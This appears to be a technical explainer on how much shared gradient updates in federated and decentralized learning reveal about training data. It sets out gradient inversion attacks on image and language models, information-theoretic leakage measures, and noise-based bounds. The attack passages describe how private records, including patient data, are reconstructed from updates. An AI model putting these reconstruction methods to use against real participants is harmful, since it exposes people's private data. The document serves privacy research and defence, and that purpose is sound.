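# Measuring information leakage from shared updates in distributed learning, and its trade-off against added noise

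## What do shared updates reveal about the training data?

In distributed learning, several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. For example, two hospitals might want a joint model to predict which heart-failure patients will need readmission, but neither is allowed to share its records with the other. Each hospital trains on its own patients and sends out only an *update*, which is either a gradient (a list of how the model's error would change with each parameter) or the change in the parameters after some local training. Because each update is computed from the patient records, an outsider can sometimes work backwards from the update to the records.

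The hospital example is real. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers did this. The national privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project went no further.

### One round of training

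In *federated learning* a central server runs the process. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, set out a round in three steps. The server sends the current parameters $\theta^{(t)}$ to $N$ participants. Participant $i$ draws a batch of $B$ examples from its own data, computes the gradient of the loss (a number for how wrong the model is) on each example, and returns the average, $g_i^{(t)}$. The server then averages over participants and takes a step of size $\eta$:

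$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i^{(t)}$$

This version, in which each participant sends one gradient per round, is called FedSGD. In FedAvg, each participant takes many gradient steps and then sends the net change as its update.

Without a server, the participants are nodes on a graph and communicate only with their neighbours. *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning* (2025) describes the usual scheme, gossip averaging. Each node adds its update to its own copy of the model, along with noise if the protocol uses it, and then replaces the result with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' results. The weights form a matrix $W$, whose entry is zero for any two nodes that are not neighbours. Each row and each column of $W$ sums to one, so this averaging step leaves the average over the whole network unchanged.

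Suppose three nodes in a line hold the numbers 3, 6 and 0. At each exchange, every node replaces its number with a weighted average, giving each neighbour weight ⅓ and itself the remaining weight. After one exchange they hold 4, 3 and 2, and after many they all hold numbers close to 3, the true mean. The first node has received the 6 directly but never the 0. One advantage of such networks, as *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026) points out, is that they keep working when a device drops out, because information can still travel by another path.

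### A layer that gives its input away

Shared updates can reveal private information about the training data, even when the model is a single linear layer. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) wrongly states that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users", although it also lists gradient leakage among the known attacks.

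A linear layer with one output computes $z = w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the input, $w$ the weights and $b$ the bias. Write $\delta = \partial L/\partial z$ for the error signal, the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with the output. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

The participant sends both the weight gradient, $\delta x$, and the bias gradient, $\delta$, so the receiver can divide the first by the second to recover the input $x$. With input (2, −1) and error signal 0.5, the weight gradient is (1, −0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5, and dividing them gives exactly (2, −1). This works whenever $\delta$ is nonzero, and the receiver needs neither the label nor any guess about the data. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation for a layer followed by a ReLU, a common function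 that keeps positive outputs and sets the rest to zero. Where the ReLU blocks a neuron's output, $\delta$ is zero and that neuron reveals nothing about that input.

Recovering an input is harder with a batch, because the participant sends only the average gradient. If the batch also contains a second example, (0, 3), with error signal 0.25, the averaged gradients are (0.5, 0.125) for the weights and 0.375 for the bias. Dividing them gives (1.33, 0.33), which is two-thirds of the first input plus one-third of the second. If the second error signal were −0.25, the result would be (4, −5), which resembles neither input. So averaging hides individual examples in this layer, at least when every example in the batch passes through the same neuron.

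### What attackers recover from real models

Real layers have many neurons, though, and each one responds to a different part of the batch. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. When a neuron fires for only one image, the division recovers that image exactly. The attacker then computes what that image contributed to the whole gradient, subtracts it, and looks for neurons that now have only one image left. The subtraction requires the image's label, so the attacker tries every label and keeps the one whose predicted bias gradient matches the observed one. A false candidate is a blend of images and produces no match for any label, so the attacker can identify true recoveries without seeing the data.

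On ImageNet photographs, this method recovers 94.7% of a batch of 128. The setting is narrow, with a two-layer network whose first layer is fully connected, freshly initialised weights and a single gradient step. Recovery also varies with the data. On MNIST's handwritten digits, it falls from 48.4% for a batch of 64 to 1.7% for a batch of 128. The method recovers unusual images first because they activate neurons that rarely fire, so people with unusual records are the most exposed. In one batch of 256, five passes recovered 61 images, mostly atypical ones, before the process stalled.

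Most image models do not begin with a fully connected layer. Against those, *gradient inversion* (the general name for reconstructing training examples from a gradient) usually means a search. The attacker starts from noise, computes the gradient that this guess would have produced, and keeps adjusting the guess to shrink the mismatch:

$$\min_{x,\,y}\; d\big(\nabla L(x,y),\ \nabla L(x^*,y^*)\big)$$

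Here $(x^*, y^*)$ is the true example with its label and $d$ is some measure of distance.

Valadi and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from the updates of modern ImageNet models and mostly got noise, a less alarming result than early demonstrations had produced. They made the attack easier by using one image per batch and assuming the labels were known. Even so, only Swin-T yielded recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch ruined it. To see why the search fails, they moved step by step from noise towards the true image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. For two object detectors in their ordinary training mode, YOLOv8-nano and DETR, the mismatch with the shared update could not guide a search to the true image, because the best random step reduced it more than the step towards the image did in 97% and 91% of comparisons, respectively.

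These negative results cover one kind of attack, tested on one target image per setting, and Valadi and colleagues exclude attackers who have a trained model of what images look like. They also warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the configurations that did leak. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reports much better reconstructions from vision transformers fine-tuned through low-rank adapters, which are small matrices that participants train in place of the full model. At a batch size of four, its method raised the structural similarity of an existing attack's output from 0.126 to 0.628, where 1 is a perfect copy. The gains shrank at batch sizes of 16 and 32.

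Text leaks more readily. The attention layers of a language model contain linear maps, so their weight gradients are again products of inputs and error signals. When the batch has fewer tokens (words or word fragments) than the model has hidden dimensions, the gradient defines a small subspace that must contain the true token vectors. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) searches for token vectors that fit this subspace, and recovers short passages from Gemma-3-4B's gradients almost word for word. Sending the gradients in 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision gave little protection, lowering the recovery score from 99.1 to 94.5 at a batch size of four. The method weakens as the token count approaches the hidden dimension, because the subspace then fills the whole space and no longer rules out any tokens.

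*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) recovers more from long texts. It generates candidate sentences, using a language model to favor fluent ones, and then picks the small set whose gradients add up to the observed gradient. On film reviews, the attack still recovered some text at a batch size of 128, and taking several local training steps before sending the update did not stop it.

| Attack | Target | Measure | Result by batch size |
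|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | Swin-T, ImageNet photograph | Structural similarity (0–1) | 0.387 at 1; 0.108 at 2 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B, 16-token passages | ROUGE-1: overlap in single tokens (0–100) | 98.8 at 1; 98.9 at 2; 99.1 at 4; 92.2 at 8 |
| Li and Li | GPT-J-6B, film reviews | ROUGE-L: overlap in order (0–100) | 89.3 at 4; 73.5 at 8; 76.4 at 16 |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Two-layer network, ImageNet photographs | Images recovered exactly | 99.7% at 64; 94.7% at 128; 17.5% at 256; 0.7% at 1,024 |

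Larger batches make all four attacks less effective, but the batch size at which the effect becomes noticeable ranges from two images to a couple of hundred, so readers can't infer a safe batch size from this table.

### Who is looking, and at what

The attacks in the table all assume an *honest-but-curious* node, which is a server or participant that follows the training protocol but tries to learn others' data from what it legitimately receives. Several such nodes may form a *coalition* by pooling everything they have seen. Elkordy and colleagues allow the server to join a coalition with any group of participants. The *view* of a node or coalition consists of every message it has received, its own data and its own random draws.

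A server and participants who pool what they know can learn much more than each could alone. Suppose three participants use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of their updates. If two of them collude with the server, they can subtract their own updates from the sum to recover the third participant's update.

A *malicious* server changes the model before sending it out, so that training data is easier to reconstruct from the returned gradients. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi compared this with the passive attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. At a batch size of 256, the passive attack recovers 21.5% of the images, while a server that resets the first layer's biases using one spare batch of similar pictures recovers 99.9%.

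Such tampering often leaves traces. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, point out that if the server inserts an extra layer, standard software either raises an error when the participant loads the model or ignores the layer. They add that hand-crafted weights show patterns a participant can check for. They concede that one attack, SEER, evades these checks because its weights come from ordinary optimisation, but argue that it depends on batch normalisation and a single local step, both of which many federated systems avoid. These points are reassuring only where participants use such a system or check the model they receive. A leakage bound that relies on how gradients behave in ordinary training also may not hold once the server has rewritten the model.

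### Counting in bits

A measured success rate applies only to the attack tested, and attacks keep improving. *SPEAR++* (2025) made a passive attack on linear layers with ReLU work on batches ten times larger than its predecessor could handle. Within a year, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered nearly complete batches of 128 at a network width where, they report, *SPEAR++* handles about 65. Information theory offers defenders a limit on leakage that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

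It starts from uncertainty. The *entropy* of a quantity $X$ that takes value $x$ with probability $p(x)$ is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits, or in nats if the logarithms are natural. One nat is about 1.443 bits. Suppose a patient's record $X$ consists of two independent yes-or-no answers, $A$ and $B$, each equally likely to be yes or no. The four possible records are then equally likely, so $H(X) = 2$ bits.

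Now an observer learns $Y$, the number of yes answers. If the count is 0 or 2, the observer knows the whole record. If it is 1, which happens half the time, two records remain possible and one bit of uncertainty is left. On average half a bit remains, written $H(X|Y) = 0.5$. The *mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y) = 2 - 0.5 = 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

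This measure is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and it cannot exceed $H(X)$. It is an average, so it can understate the leakage for some patients. In this example, $Y$ reveals the full two bits for half of them.

Training sends many messages, and the *chain rule* adds them up:

$$I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z\,|\,Y)$$

The second term is the information $Z$ adds for someone who already has $Y$. Suppose the observer knows the count and then learns the answer $A$. $A$ provides one bit on its own but adds only half a bit after the count, because half the time the observer already knew the record. The total is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 bits.

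The second message can also reveal more when combined with the first than it would alone. Suppose a secret coin toss decides whether to flip the answer $A$ before one node receives it, and another node knows the result of the toss. Neither node alone learns anything about $A$, but together they know it exactly, so the first message contributes 0 bits and the second contributes 1 bit. Adding up what the members of a coalition know separately therefore doesn't measure what they know together.

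The last tool is the *data processing inequality*. If someone computes $Z$ from $Y$ without any further access to $X$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

If the observer keeps only whether the count was zero, the information falls from 1.5 bits to 0.81. The chain rule implies that processing $Y$ into $Z$ cannot add information about $X$. Expanding $I(X;Y,Z)$ with $Y$ first gives $I(X;Y)$, because $Z$ adds nothing once $Y$ is known. Expanding it with $Z$ first gives $I(X;Z)$ plus a term that cannot be negative, so $I(X;Z)$ is at most $I(X;Y)$.

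If $X$ is the training data, $Y$ the attacker's view and $Z$ the reconstruction, the inequality applies to every attack, whatever its method or computing power. An attacker's general knowledge, such as how English sentences are usually structured, is part of the probabilities assigned before the update arrives, and only the further reduction in uncertainty counts as leakage.

The inequality does not let us infer low mutual information from a failed reconstruction. Valadi and colleagues interpret their failed reconstructions as "information insufficiency", by which they mean that gradient matching cannot extract the image. But a gradient may determine an image completely, so that $I(X;Y) = H(X)$ as in the linear layer, and still give gradient matching no useful search direction.

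## How is one participant's leakage measured in bits?

The number of bits leaked depends on what counts as the secret, what the attacker sees and already knows, and how the data are distributed. Researchers make different choices about these, so the same training round can leak half a bit under one definition and infinitely many bits under another.

### An update, a dataset or a single record

Elkordy and colleagues treat a participant's update as the secret. Their server sees only the sum of all $N$ updates, and they measure the leakage in round $t$ as

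$$I_{\text{priv}}^{(t)} = \max_{i}\; I\Big(g_i^{(t)};\ \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j^{(t)}\ \Big|\ \text{the sums from earlier rounds}\Big)$$

The server already has the earlier sums, so the formula counts only the information the new sum adds. *FedAttr* (2026) uses a similar measure for a server that requests sums over different subsets of participants and combines them into a noisy estimate of one participant's update.

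Elkordy and colleagues also define leakage about participant $i$'s whole dataset $D_i$ over $T$ rounds:

$$I_{\text{data}} = \max_{i}\; I\Big(D_i;\ \Big\{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{j} g_j^{(t)}\Big\}_{t=1}^{T}\Big)$$

In a single round with independent participants, the sum of the updates leaks no more information about a participant's data $D_i$ than about that participant's update. This follows from the data processing inequality, because the sum depends on $D_i$ only through the update.

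A patient, however, cares about one record. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, consider a database of records $X_1,\dots,X_n$ and a randomised release $Y$. They write $X^{-i}$ for every record except $X_i$. The release satisfies *mutual-information differential privacy* (MI-DP) at level $\varepsilon$ if

$$\sup_{i,\,P}\; I(X_i;\,Y \mid X^{-i}) \le \varepsilon$$

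Here $P$ ranges over every joint distribution of the records, and "sup" means the smallest number that none of the values exceeds. Cuff and Yu state $\varepsilon$ in nats. The attacker in this definition knows every record except one.

For federated learning, Yagli, Dytso and Poor (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error and Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, propose a measure for each participant. With $S_{k,i}$ for record $i$ of participant $k$ and $\widehat W$ for the combined model, the *per-user leakage* is

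$$\max_i\; I\big(S_{k,i};\ \widehat W \mid \mathbf{S}_k^{-i}\big)$$

This attacker knows participant $k$'s other records but nobody else's, and the data follow one fixed distribution.

A small example shows how far apart these definitions are. Two hospitals each hold ten blood-pressure readings. Treat all twenty as independent draws from one normal distribution. Each hospital sends its exact mean, and the server publishes the exact mean of all twenty readings. For normal variables, everything the attacker doesn't know acts as noise, and the leakage is

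$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\text{variance due to the secret}}{\text{variance due to everything else unknown}}\Big)$$

| Secret | What the attacker already knows | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital's mean | Only the distribution | 0.5 |
| All ten of its readings | Only the distribution | 0.5 |
| One reading | Only the distribution | 0.037 |
| One reading | The same hospital's other nine | 0.069 |
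| One reading | All nineteen others | Infinite |

The fourth row is the per-user leakage, where the other hospital's ten readings mask one unknown reading. With $K$ participants holding $n$ readings each, it is $\tfrac12\log_2\big(1+\tfrac{1}{n(K-1)}\big)$. Yagli and colleagues write that this leakage "increases" as users join, but under their formula it falls from 0.069 bits with two hospitals to 0.007 with eleven.

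The last row shows the attacker MI-DP assumes. If the other hospital colluded with the server and also knew the nine remaining readings, it could subtract the nineteen known values and recover the twentieth exactly. The per-user figure of 0.069 bits does not reflect this risk.

When records are independent, knowing more of them never lowers the leakage about the remaining one, so the MI-DP bound, which assumes an attacker who knows all the other records, also holds for attackers who know fewer. This can fail when records are correlated. Cuff and Yu describe a database in which everyone has the same yes-or-no answer and a curator publishes the mean with a little noise. Someone who knows none of the answers learns nearly one bit about each person. Someone who already knows everyone else's answer learns nothing new about the remaining person, so the conditional information is zero.

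A limit on what leaks about each record also doesn't limit what leaks about a participant's whole dataset. Cuff and Yu show this with a release about two real-valued records. With probability $\varepsilon$, the release gives the records' shared value if they are equal, or a marker meaning "different" if they are not. The rest of the time it is blank. Someone who knows one record learns at most $\varepsilon$ bits about the other, because the release tells them only whether the two are equal, and only with probability $\varepsilon$. But if the records are always equal, someone who knows neither receives the whole value with probability $\varepsilon$, and the information about the pair is infinite. If each record can take only finitely many values, the leakage about a group of records is again limited.

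Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022), in *Pufferfish Privacy*, measure how much information a release gives about a secret the analyst chooses, given whatever is public. The secret could be a hospital's entire dataset, and MI-DP is a special case of their definition. Prakash, Dhakal and colleagues (2020), in *Coded Computing for Low-Latency Federated Learning over Wireless Edge Networks*, instead apply MI-DP to each participant separately, for a protocol in which participants share random mixtures of their records before training.

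### Which distribution, and which participant?

Calculating mutual information requires specifying how likely each possible dataset is. Suppose a clinic reports whether a patient has a certain condition, but flips the answer with probability ¼. If half of all patients have the condition, the report carries 0.19 bits of information about the true answer. If 1% have it, a report flipped with the same probability carries only 0.008 bits, because there is less to learn on average.

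Maximising over distributions removes this dependence and gives 0.19 bits, which holds for any population. Cuff and Yu consider the maximisation essential because privacy should depend on the mechanism, not on a guess about the data. Yagli and colleagues fix the distribution to make the leakage easier to compute. They also restate MI-DP with all records drawn independently from one distribution, which is a weaker requirement than Cuff and Yu's.

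An assumed distribution gives a smaller and often more informative number than the worst case over all distributions, at least when the assumption is roughly right. In the hospital example, the worst case is infinite however many hospitals join, so it is useless. The assumed distribution accounts for the protection that other people's data provide. But that protection depends on the assumption, and a hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's may not get it.

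Papers also differ in which participant they measure. Elkordy and colleagues take the maximum, so their figure covers the most exposed participant. *Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air* (2025), which studies training over radio links, measures the information between a typical participant's gradient and the global one, on the grounds that worst cases are rare. If one participant in a hundred leaks 100 bits and the others leak none, the maximum is 100 bits and the average is 1 bit. The maximum and the average are equal when data are i.i.d. (independent draws from one shared distribution), because every participant then leaks the same amount. Elkordy and colleagues assume i.i.d. data in their theory, so taking the maximum matters mainly outside that theory, when participants differ.

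Even the maximum over participants averages over the data each one might hold, so it can hide a rare record.

### Why exact updates can leak infinitely many bits

The infinite entry in the table comes from treating a blood-pressure reading as a real number with endless digits. If a number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each of its binary digits carries one bit of information, so disclosing the number exactly leaks infinitely many bits.

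*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves a general version. If the input and output both have continuous distributions, and the output is an exact, continuous function of the input, their mutual information is infinite. This is because a range of outputs can be divided into $m$ equally likely cells. Seeing the output reveals which cell it is in, so the information about the input grows with $\log m$, and $m$ has no limit. A noise-free gradient computed from continuous data meets these conditions.

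An attacker may be unable to recover the data even when the leaked information is infinite. The exact sum of two independent normal readings carries infinitely many bits about the pair, because it specifies one number exactly. But infinitely many pairs have that sum, and the sum carries only half a bit about either reading alone. Infinite values also make the measure useless for comparisons, because a protocol that reveals one exact sum and a protocol that reveals everything both score infinity.

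Real records have finite precision. A blood pressure recorded as a whole number from 50 to 250 has fewer than 8 bits of entropy, so no release can leak more than that about it. Rounding an output also limits it to a finite amount of information. *GILBO* (2018) calculates that a number between −1 and 1, stored as a 32-bit float, carries 26 bits about the original real number, and that its sign alone carries 1 bit.

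Rounding makes the leakage finite, but it can still be large. The smallest MNIST models that Elkordy and colleagues train have about 7,850 parameters. At 32 bits each, one update could carry 251,200 bits, more than the 200,704 bits in a batch of 32 uncompressed MNIST images. For digital data, then, the infinite result means that an exact update may determine everything in the batch. A lower limit requires noise, or uncertainty about the other participants' data.

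### Estimating leakage with a neural network

The formula in the hospital example works because the readings are normally distributed. Nobody has such a formula for the gradients of a deep network, so researchers estimate the leakage from samples. A crude method sorts the values into bins and counts how many fall in each, but *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) shows that the estimate depends on the bins. If the bins are wide, most points fall into the same one and the estimate drops to nearly zero.

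Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, train a neural network to do the estimating. Their method, MINE, compares real pairs, such as an update and the sum it went into, with mismatched pairs. The more the two kinds differ, the higher the mutual information. In nats,

$$I(X;Y) = \sup_T\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\,[T(X,Y)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\,\big[e^{T(X,Y)}\big]\Big\}$$

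where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average and $T$ is any function that assigns a score to a pair. Suppose $X$ is a fair coin toss and $Y$ is a copy of it. Let $T$ be $\ln 2$ when the two agree and hugely negative when they don't. Real pairs always agree, so the first term is $\ln 2$. Half of the mismatched pairs agree by chance and contribute $e^{\ln 2}=2$ each, so the second average is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The result is $\ln 2$ nats, or 1 bit, which is correct.

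MINE uses a network for $T$ and trains it as follows:

1. Draw a batch of real pairs.
2. Shuffle the $Y$ values to make mismatched pairs.
3. Compute the expression in braces from these samples.
4. Adjust the network's weights to increase it, then repeat.

Small batches bias the gradient of the logarithm, so Belghazi and colleagues replace one of its terms with a moving average over past batches.

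With exact averages, every choice of $T$ gives a lower bound on the true mutual information, but a privacy guarantee needs an upper bound. A low MINE value may mean that little information leaks, or that the network missed a dependence that a more capable attacker would exploit.

With finite samples, the estimate isn't even a reliable lower bound. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out that a few very rare mismatched pairs can dominate the average of $e^T$ without appearing in the sample. A network could output its maximum for every real pair in the sample and zero for every mismatched one, and the estimate would then equal that maximum regardless of the true mutual information.

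They also prove a limit on any method that turns $N$ samples into a lower bound and is right at least 99% of the time for every distribution. With probability at least 96%, the bound it gives is no higher than $2\ln N + 5$ nats. This limit is 27 bits for a thousand samples and 47 bits for a million. Certifying 567 bits, the entropy that Elkordy and colleagues give for one MNIST image, would take about $10^{84}$ samples.

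McAllester and Stratos found that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the largest score the network can give. An earlier theorem by Belghazi and colleagues had required far fewer samples, but its proof contained an error, which McAllester and Stratos identified. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) adds that the estimate's variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information, even if the network has found the best possible $T$. At 29 bits of mutual information, about 537 million samples are needed to reduce the standard deviation to one nat.

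Guarantees are possible under stronger assumptions. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) cites an error bound for "sufficiently regular" distributions on a bounded region, though the error grows with the number of dimensions. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. This handled large values better in their experiments, but it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

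MINE did well on normal variables with up to twenty dimensions, where Belghazi and colleagues could check its estimates, but model updates have thousands of dimensions. I would trust it more for comparing settings than for measuring how many bits leak, and even the comparisons need care if the dependence is harder to learn in some settings than in others.

### A percentage of what?

A raw figure such as 300 bits is hard to interpret, so Elkordy and colleagues divide the leakage by the entropy of the data. They estimate the entropy of one image at 567 bits for MNIST and 1,403 bits for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and multiply by the number of images to get the total.

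These entropies are also MINE estimates. The limit of McAllester and Stratos applies to entropy too, and with MNIST's 60,000 training images, no method of the kind they consider can certify more than about 39 bits. Storing an image uncompressed takes 6,272 bits. The estimate of 567 bits may be sensible, but many other values between those two numbers are possible. If the true entropy were half as large, every percentage would double.

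The leakage percentage also depends on which entropy is the denominator. Elkordy and colleagues use the entropy of one batch of 32 images for FedSGD and that of a participant's full set of 1,200 images for FedAvg, which is 37.5 times as large. The same number of bits is therefore a much smaller percentage under FedAvg. The percentage also averages leakage over the images. If all the leakage were about one image in a batch of 32, 2% of the batch's entropy would be 64% of that image's entropy.

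The numerator and denominator have a more serious mismatch. To collect samples for MINE, Elkordy and colleagues repeatedly draw batches from the same 1,200 images. The model is fixed within a round, so the only uncertainty about a participant's update is which images went into the batch. There are about $2^{119}$ ways to choose 16 images from 1,200, so the update has at most 119 bits of entropy, and no observer can learn more than that about it. The estimated entropy of 16 images is 9,072 bits. Under this sampling scheme, the true leakage therefore can't exceed 1.3% of the denominator, but the reported value for this batch size with more than 20 participants is around 4%. MINE's estimate thus seems to be about three times the maximum possible leakage.

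### Gradient uniqueness

Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, avoid training an estimator. They score each training example by how unusual its gradient is. For example $j$ at training step $i$, with gradient $g_{ij}$, the *gradient uniqueness* is

$$\mathrm{GNQ}_{ij} = g_{ij}^{\top}\Big(\sum_{k\neq j} g_{ik}g_{ik}^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} g_{ij}$$

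where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant and $I$ here is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets records the directions in which the other gradients point. Take three examples with gradients (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let $\lambda = 0.1$. Each of the first two has a partner pointing the same way and scores 0.91. The third has none and scores 10.

The secret here is a single yes-or-no fact $T_j$: whether example $j$ was in the training set at all. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, so these results aren't comparable with figures for a whole update. The derivation uses the data processing inequality and the chain rule to bound what the final model $\theta_{\text{final}}$ reveals by a sum over training steps:

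$$I(T_j;\theta_{\text{final}}) \le \sum_i I(T_j;\hat g_i \mid \theta_i)$$

where $\hat g_i$ is the batch gradient and $\theta_i$ the model at step $i$. To evaluate each term, Abdelghafar and colleagues assume that the batch gradient is approximately normal. Its entropy then depends only on its covariance, and including example $j$ changes that covariance in one direction, that of $g_{ij}$. The resulting expression increases with the gradient uniqueness.

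The derivation of gradient uniqueness assumes a normal distribution because it has the highest entropy for a given covariance. That argument works for only part of the formula, because mutual information is one entropy minus another, and overstating the subtracted entropy can make the leakage look too small. The constant $\lambda$ can also make the leakage look too small, because it enters the formula as random noise would, although training adds none. Gradient uniqueness is therefore better read as a score derived from an approximate bound than as a proven limit on leakage.

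The score takes little computation. The matrix in the formula has a row and a column for every model parameter, but Abdelghafar and colleagues rearrange the algebra so that they need only the inner products between gradients in the same batch. For a linear layer, each of these is the inner product of the two examples' inputs multiplied by the inner product of their error signals, and training computes the inputs and error signals anyway. Computing the score on GPT-2 raised the time per training step from 0.53 to 0.59 seconds. The shortcut compares each example only with others in its batch, which stand in for the full dataset.

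To test the score, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd falsehoods, such as a claim that spaghetti grows in underwater caves. They then gave the model the first 12 tokens of a sentence and checked whether it reproduced the rest exactly.

| Sentences chosen by | Recovered from top 20 | From top 40 | From top 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient uniqueness | 20 | 35 | 64 |
| Counterfactual memorisation | 7 | 19 | 41 |

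Counterfactual memorisation compares models trained with and without an example, so it takes many training runs. The attack recovered 5 sentences from one random selection of 20 and 9 from another. Most of the high-scoring sentences are falsehoods, which were also easier to extract, so part of this success comes from separating falsehoods from facts.

A second test used a GPT-2 model trained on news articles for 100 epochs (passes through the data). Extraction generally succeeded more often as the score rose, but the success rate was about 70% in the highest-scoring group, lower than the nearly 90% in the next one. Both tests concern someone who has only the finished model. A server in federated learning also sees what participants send during training, which the bound on the final model doesn't cover.

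## How does added noise limit the leakage?

An exact update can leak infinitely many bits, and estimators such as MINE can't provide a guaranteed upper limit on the leakage. A participant can guarantee a limit by adding random noise to the update before sending it. This limit depends only on how much the update varies and how much noise the participant adds, and it holds against every attack on the noisy update.

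### One noisy number

Suppose a participant wants to send one coordinate $X$ of its update, where $X$ has variance $P$. It draws Gaussian noise $Z$ with variance $\sigma^2$, independently of $X$, and sends $Y = X + Z$.

For continuous quantities, *differential entropy* takes the place of entropy. If $Y$ has density $f$, it is

$$h(Y) = -\int f(y)\log_2 f(y)\,dy$$

This can be negative, so it isn't a count of bits. A number spread evenly over an interval of length ½ has a differential entropy of −1. But the difference between two differential entropies does measure information:

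$$I(X;Y) = h(Y) - h(Y\mid X)$$

The second term, $h(Y\mid X)$, equals $h(Z)$ because the noise is the only source of uncertainty about $Y$ once $X$ is known. For normal noise, this is $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$.

The first term depends on the distribution of $X$, which nobody knows. However, $X$ and $Z$ are independent, so their variances add, and $Y$ has variance $P+\sigma^2$. The normal distribution has the largest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so $h(Y)$ is at most $\tfrac12\log_2\big(2\pi e(P+\sigma^2)\big)$. Subtracting the second term gives

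$$I(X;Y) \le \tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{P}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

To see why the normal distribution has the largest entropy, let $g$ be the normal density with the same mean and variance as $f$. The logarithm of $g$ is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from the mean. Its average therefore depends only on the variance, and is the same under $f$ as under $g$. This gives

$$h(g) - h(f) = \int f(y)\log_2\frac{f(y)}{g(y)}\,dy \ge 0$$

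The integral is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $f$ is from $g$, which is never negative.

When the noise variance $\sigma^2$ equals the signal power $P$, the leakage is at most half a bit. With $P = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 100$, it is at most 0.0072 bits. By the data processing inequality, the same limit applies to leakage about the data used to compute the update.

The true leakage can be much lower than the limit. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, prove that the gap is exactly the KL divergence between the noisy output's distribution and the normal distribution with the same mean and variance. Suppose $X$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise variance is 0.0001. The limit is 6.64 bits, but $X$ contains only one bit of information. With a noise variance of 100, the noisy output is almost exactly normal, and the true leakage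 and the limit are both about 0.0072 bits. The limit is therefore loosest when there is little noise. Two protocols with the same calculated limit can also leak different amounts.

### From one number to a whole update

An update has many coordinates. Hashemi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-Robust and Privacy-Preserving Framework for FedML*, add up the limits for the separate coordinates:

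$$I \le \sum_{k=1}^{d}\tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{P_k}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

In this system, the server needs graphics processors to check participants' gradients for sabotage, but doesn't trust the processors with the gradients. A secure part of the server sends one processor the gradient plus noise, and another the gradient minus the same noise. The limit on leakage applies to each processor separately. If the two colluded, they could average their messages and recover the exact gradient.

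Adding the coordinates' limits ignores correlations, so it can overstate the leakage. Suppose two coordinates are always equal, each has variance 1, and each gets independent noise of variance 1. Their limits add up to 1 bit, but the actual leakage is less than that because both coordinates carry the same number.

To account for this, we can rotate the axes so that the coordinates of the update become uncorrelated. The variances along the new axes are the *eigenvalues* $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ of the update's covariance matrix, which lists how every pair of coordinates varies together. The rotation does not affect noise that has the same variance in every direction. In the example, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so the limit falls to $\tfrac12\log_2 3 = 0.79$ bits.

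Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, apply this to federated learning. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the update, given the model that the participant received. The maximum-entropy argument works for vectors too, with the determinant of the covariance matrix in place of the variance:

$$I \le \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\det(\Sigma+\sigma^2 I_d)}{\sigma^{2d}} = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log_2\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_i}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

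Here $I_d$ is the identity matrix. Tan and colleagues call the right-hand side the *channel capacity* of the round, treating the update as a noisy communication line from the participant's data to the server. They write $\sigma$ for the noise variance and measure capacity in nats.

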